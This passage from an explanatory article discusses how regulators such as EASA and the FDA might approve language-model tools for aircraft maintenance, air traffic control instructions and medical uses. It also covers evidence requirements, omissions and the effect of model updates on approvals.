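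Neither authority has an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning yet. A joint committee of SAE, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, is writing one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee began by publishing a statement of concerns in 2021. Publication of the standard is planned for the end of 2026, according to June 2026 workshop slides from ELISA, a project on the use of the Linux operating system in safety-critical products (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling*, 2026).

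Until authorities adopt such a standard, each applicant has to negotiate what evidence is enough. The first AI approvals will probably go to systems with narrow outputs. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names warnings of runway overruns as a likely first case, followed by detection of other aircraft. In both cases, engineers can establish the right answer by measurement.

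### A troubleshooting assistant for Lufthansa

Lufthansa Group has studied a troubleshooting assistant, based on a language model, that is similar to the invented maintenance assistant. It did so under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which lets companies explore new technology with the regulator. EASA (2025) mentions the project in its report on a conference in August 2025. The report gives no results, and such a contract is not an approval.

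Troubleshooting means tracing a symptom, such as a warning message after landing, to the part that caused it. An assistant that suggests possible causes would fall under Level 1. It wouldn't be part of the aircraft, so 25.1309 would not apply to it directly. The question would be whether a maintenance organisation may use it as a tool.

In its 2026 conference paper, EASA gives a test for whether a tool needs qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for its job. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

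A mechanic verifies an answer independently by opening the manual and finding the same torque value, not by reading the answer and considering it plausible. The experiments on how people judge chatbot answers suggest that plausibility is a poor guide.

Omissions are harder to detect than false statements. Suppose the assistant names a faulty pressure sensor, and the manual confirms that this sensor can cause the message. The manual also lists a leaking valve, which the assistant left out. The mechanic replaces the sensor, the message doesn't return during the ground test, and the aircraft leaves with the leak, even though every statement the assistant made was correct. To verify the answer fully, the mechanic has to read the whole troubleshooting procedure, which reduces the time the assistant saves. A fixed output format, in which the assistant only selects a procedure and a program displays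 all of it, would prevent such omissions but make the assistant somewhat less flexible.

### Spoken instructions from air traffic control

The American company Merlin is developing an automated flight system that interprets what air traffic controllers say over the radio. This system is harder to approve than a maintenance assistant because an error can change the aircraft's path within seconds.

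Air traffic control is an easier case in one respect, because controllers use a small vocabulary with standard phrases, and most instructions reduce to a few values such as an altitude, a heading, a speed or a radio frequency. A developer can describe this in an operational design domain (ODD) and restrict the output to those values. Conventional software can then reject an altitude below the terrain or a speed outside the aircraft's limits.

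A wrong but possible value would pass these checks. If the controller says "one zero thousand" and the system understands "one one thousand", the aircraft will level off at 11,000 feet instead of 10,000, perhaps at the altitude of another aircraft. The system could also act on an instruction meant for a flight with a similar call sign. Such an instruction is out of scope, but its wording is almost identical to that of an in-scope one.

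To catch mishearings, pilots already repeat instructions back while the controller listens for mistakes. An automated system can do the same if it reads back the value it will fly. If one component transcribes the speech for the readback while another extracts the altitude for the autopilot, the controller may hear "one zero thousand" from an aircraft climbing to 11,000 feet. The check also depends on a busy controller noticing a wrong digit, and controllers sometimes miss one.

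The system's level depends partly on whether a pilot confirms each instruction. If a pilot has to approve a new altitude first, the system only assists, which is Level 1. If it turns or climbs by itself under supervision, it belongs to Level 2, and without a pilot on board it would probably belong to Level 3. The language task is the same at every level, but a regulator needs more evidence at each higher level because fewer people are left to catch an error.

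A developer could test the interpretation on recordings of real radio traffic, which exist in large numbers. The recordings would have to include poor reception, accents, interrupted messages and controllers who depart from the standard phrases. With 30,000 instructions and no errors, the bound would again be one in 10,000. If a flight receives 20 instructions, there could be up to one misunderstanding in about 500 flights before any readback or other check. Even if those checks caught 99% of the errors, up to one could get through in every 50,000 flights.

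### Approval by intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves medical software that learns from data. It reviews each device for an intended use, so the maker of a program approved to mark possible strokes on brain scans for a radiologist needs a new review to sell it for finding tumours. The FDA requires more evidence for riskier uses.

Under both the FDA's approach and an ODD, the regulator approves a product for a purpose and doesn't have to judge everything the underlying technology could do. For example, a company could use one language model to build both a letter-writing tool, which isn't a medical device, and a program that assesses chest pain, which is.

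But the intended use depends largely on what the manufacturer claims and how it designs and markets the product. People describe their chest pain to general chatbots whether or not the developer advertises that use. If a developer states that its chatbot doesn't give medical diagnoses, the FDA may have little to review, even though the chatbot still answers these people's questions. The approved use can match the actual use only if the product stays within its scope.

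The FDA also decides differently, by weighing a device's expected benefit against its risks. It can accept a test that misses some cases if patients are better off with it than without it. Doctors miss some strokes, so a program doesn't have to approach one error in a billion to be worth having. EASA's proposed credit for a net safety benefit moves slightly toward this approach, but it keeps aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

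### What a model update does to an approval

An approval applies to a particular version. When engineers change conventional aircraft software, they use the links between requirements, code and tests to find what the change affects. They retest those parts and anything that depends on them, and can reuse much of the earlier evidence.

Retraining a language model can alter all of its parameters at once, and without traceability, nobody can show which answers stayed the same. GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors after a change of tone, which is a good reason not to assume that answers stay the same. A cautious authority would treat a retrained model as a new component and restart the count of correct answers from zero.

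Repeating an automated test is cheap, but repeating it until a model passes is misleading. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true error rate of exactly one in 10,000. Each has a 5% chance of giving 30,000 correct answers. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developer could then submit the version that passed by luck, with a certificate that appears valid. If all 20 versions face the same questions, the developer may also adapt the model to the test, deliberately or not. A regulator would have to keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and require developers to report all attempts, including failed ones.

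The FDA could reduce the burden by approving certain future changes together with the original device, which US law has explicitly allowed since December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. This works well for changes such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new type of scanner. But a plan just to "replace the language model with the next one" would be so vague that the FDA could hardly judge the consequences in advance.

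The alternative is to freeze the model. An airline can keep using one version for as long as it likes if it runs the model on its own computers. If it rents the model over the internet, it depends on the provider to keep that version available and unchanged, and providers regularly retire old versions. An airliner may stay in service for 30 years, while some companies now replace their leading models several times a year.

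An assistant built on a frozen model can still give current answers if it looks up torque values in the manual instead of recalling them from its training. The airline can then install a new edition of the manual without changing the model. It would still have to test the model with the new edition, because a new layout or an unfamiliar term could make the assistant retrieve the wrong page, but engineers could concentrate on the pages that changed.
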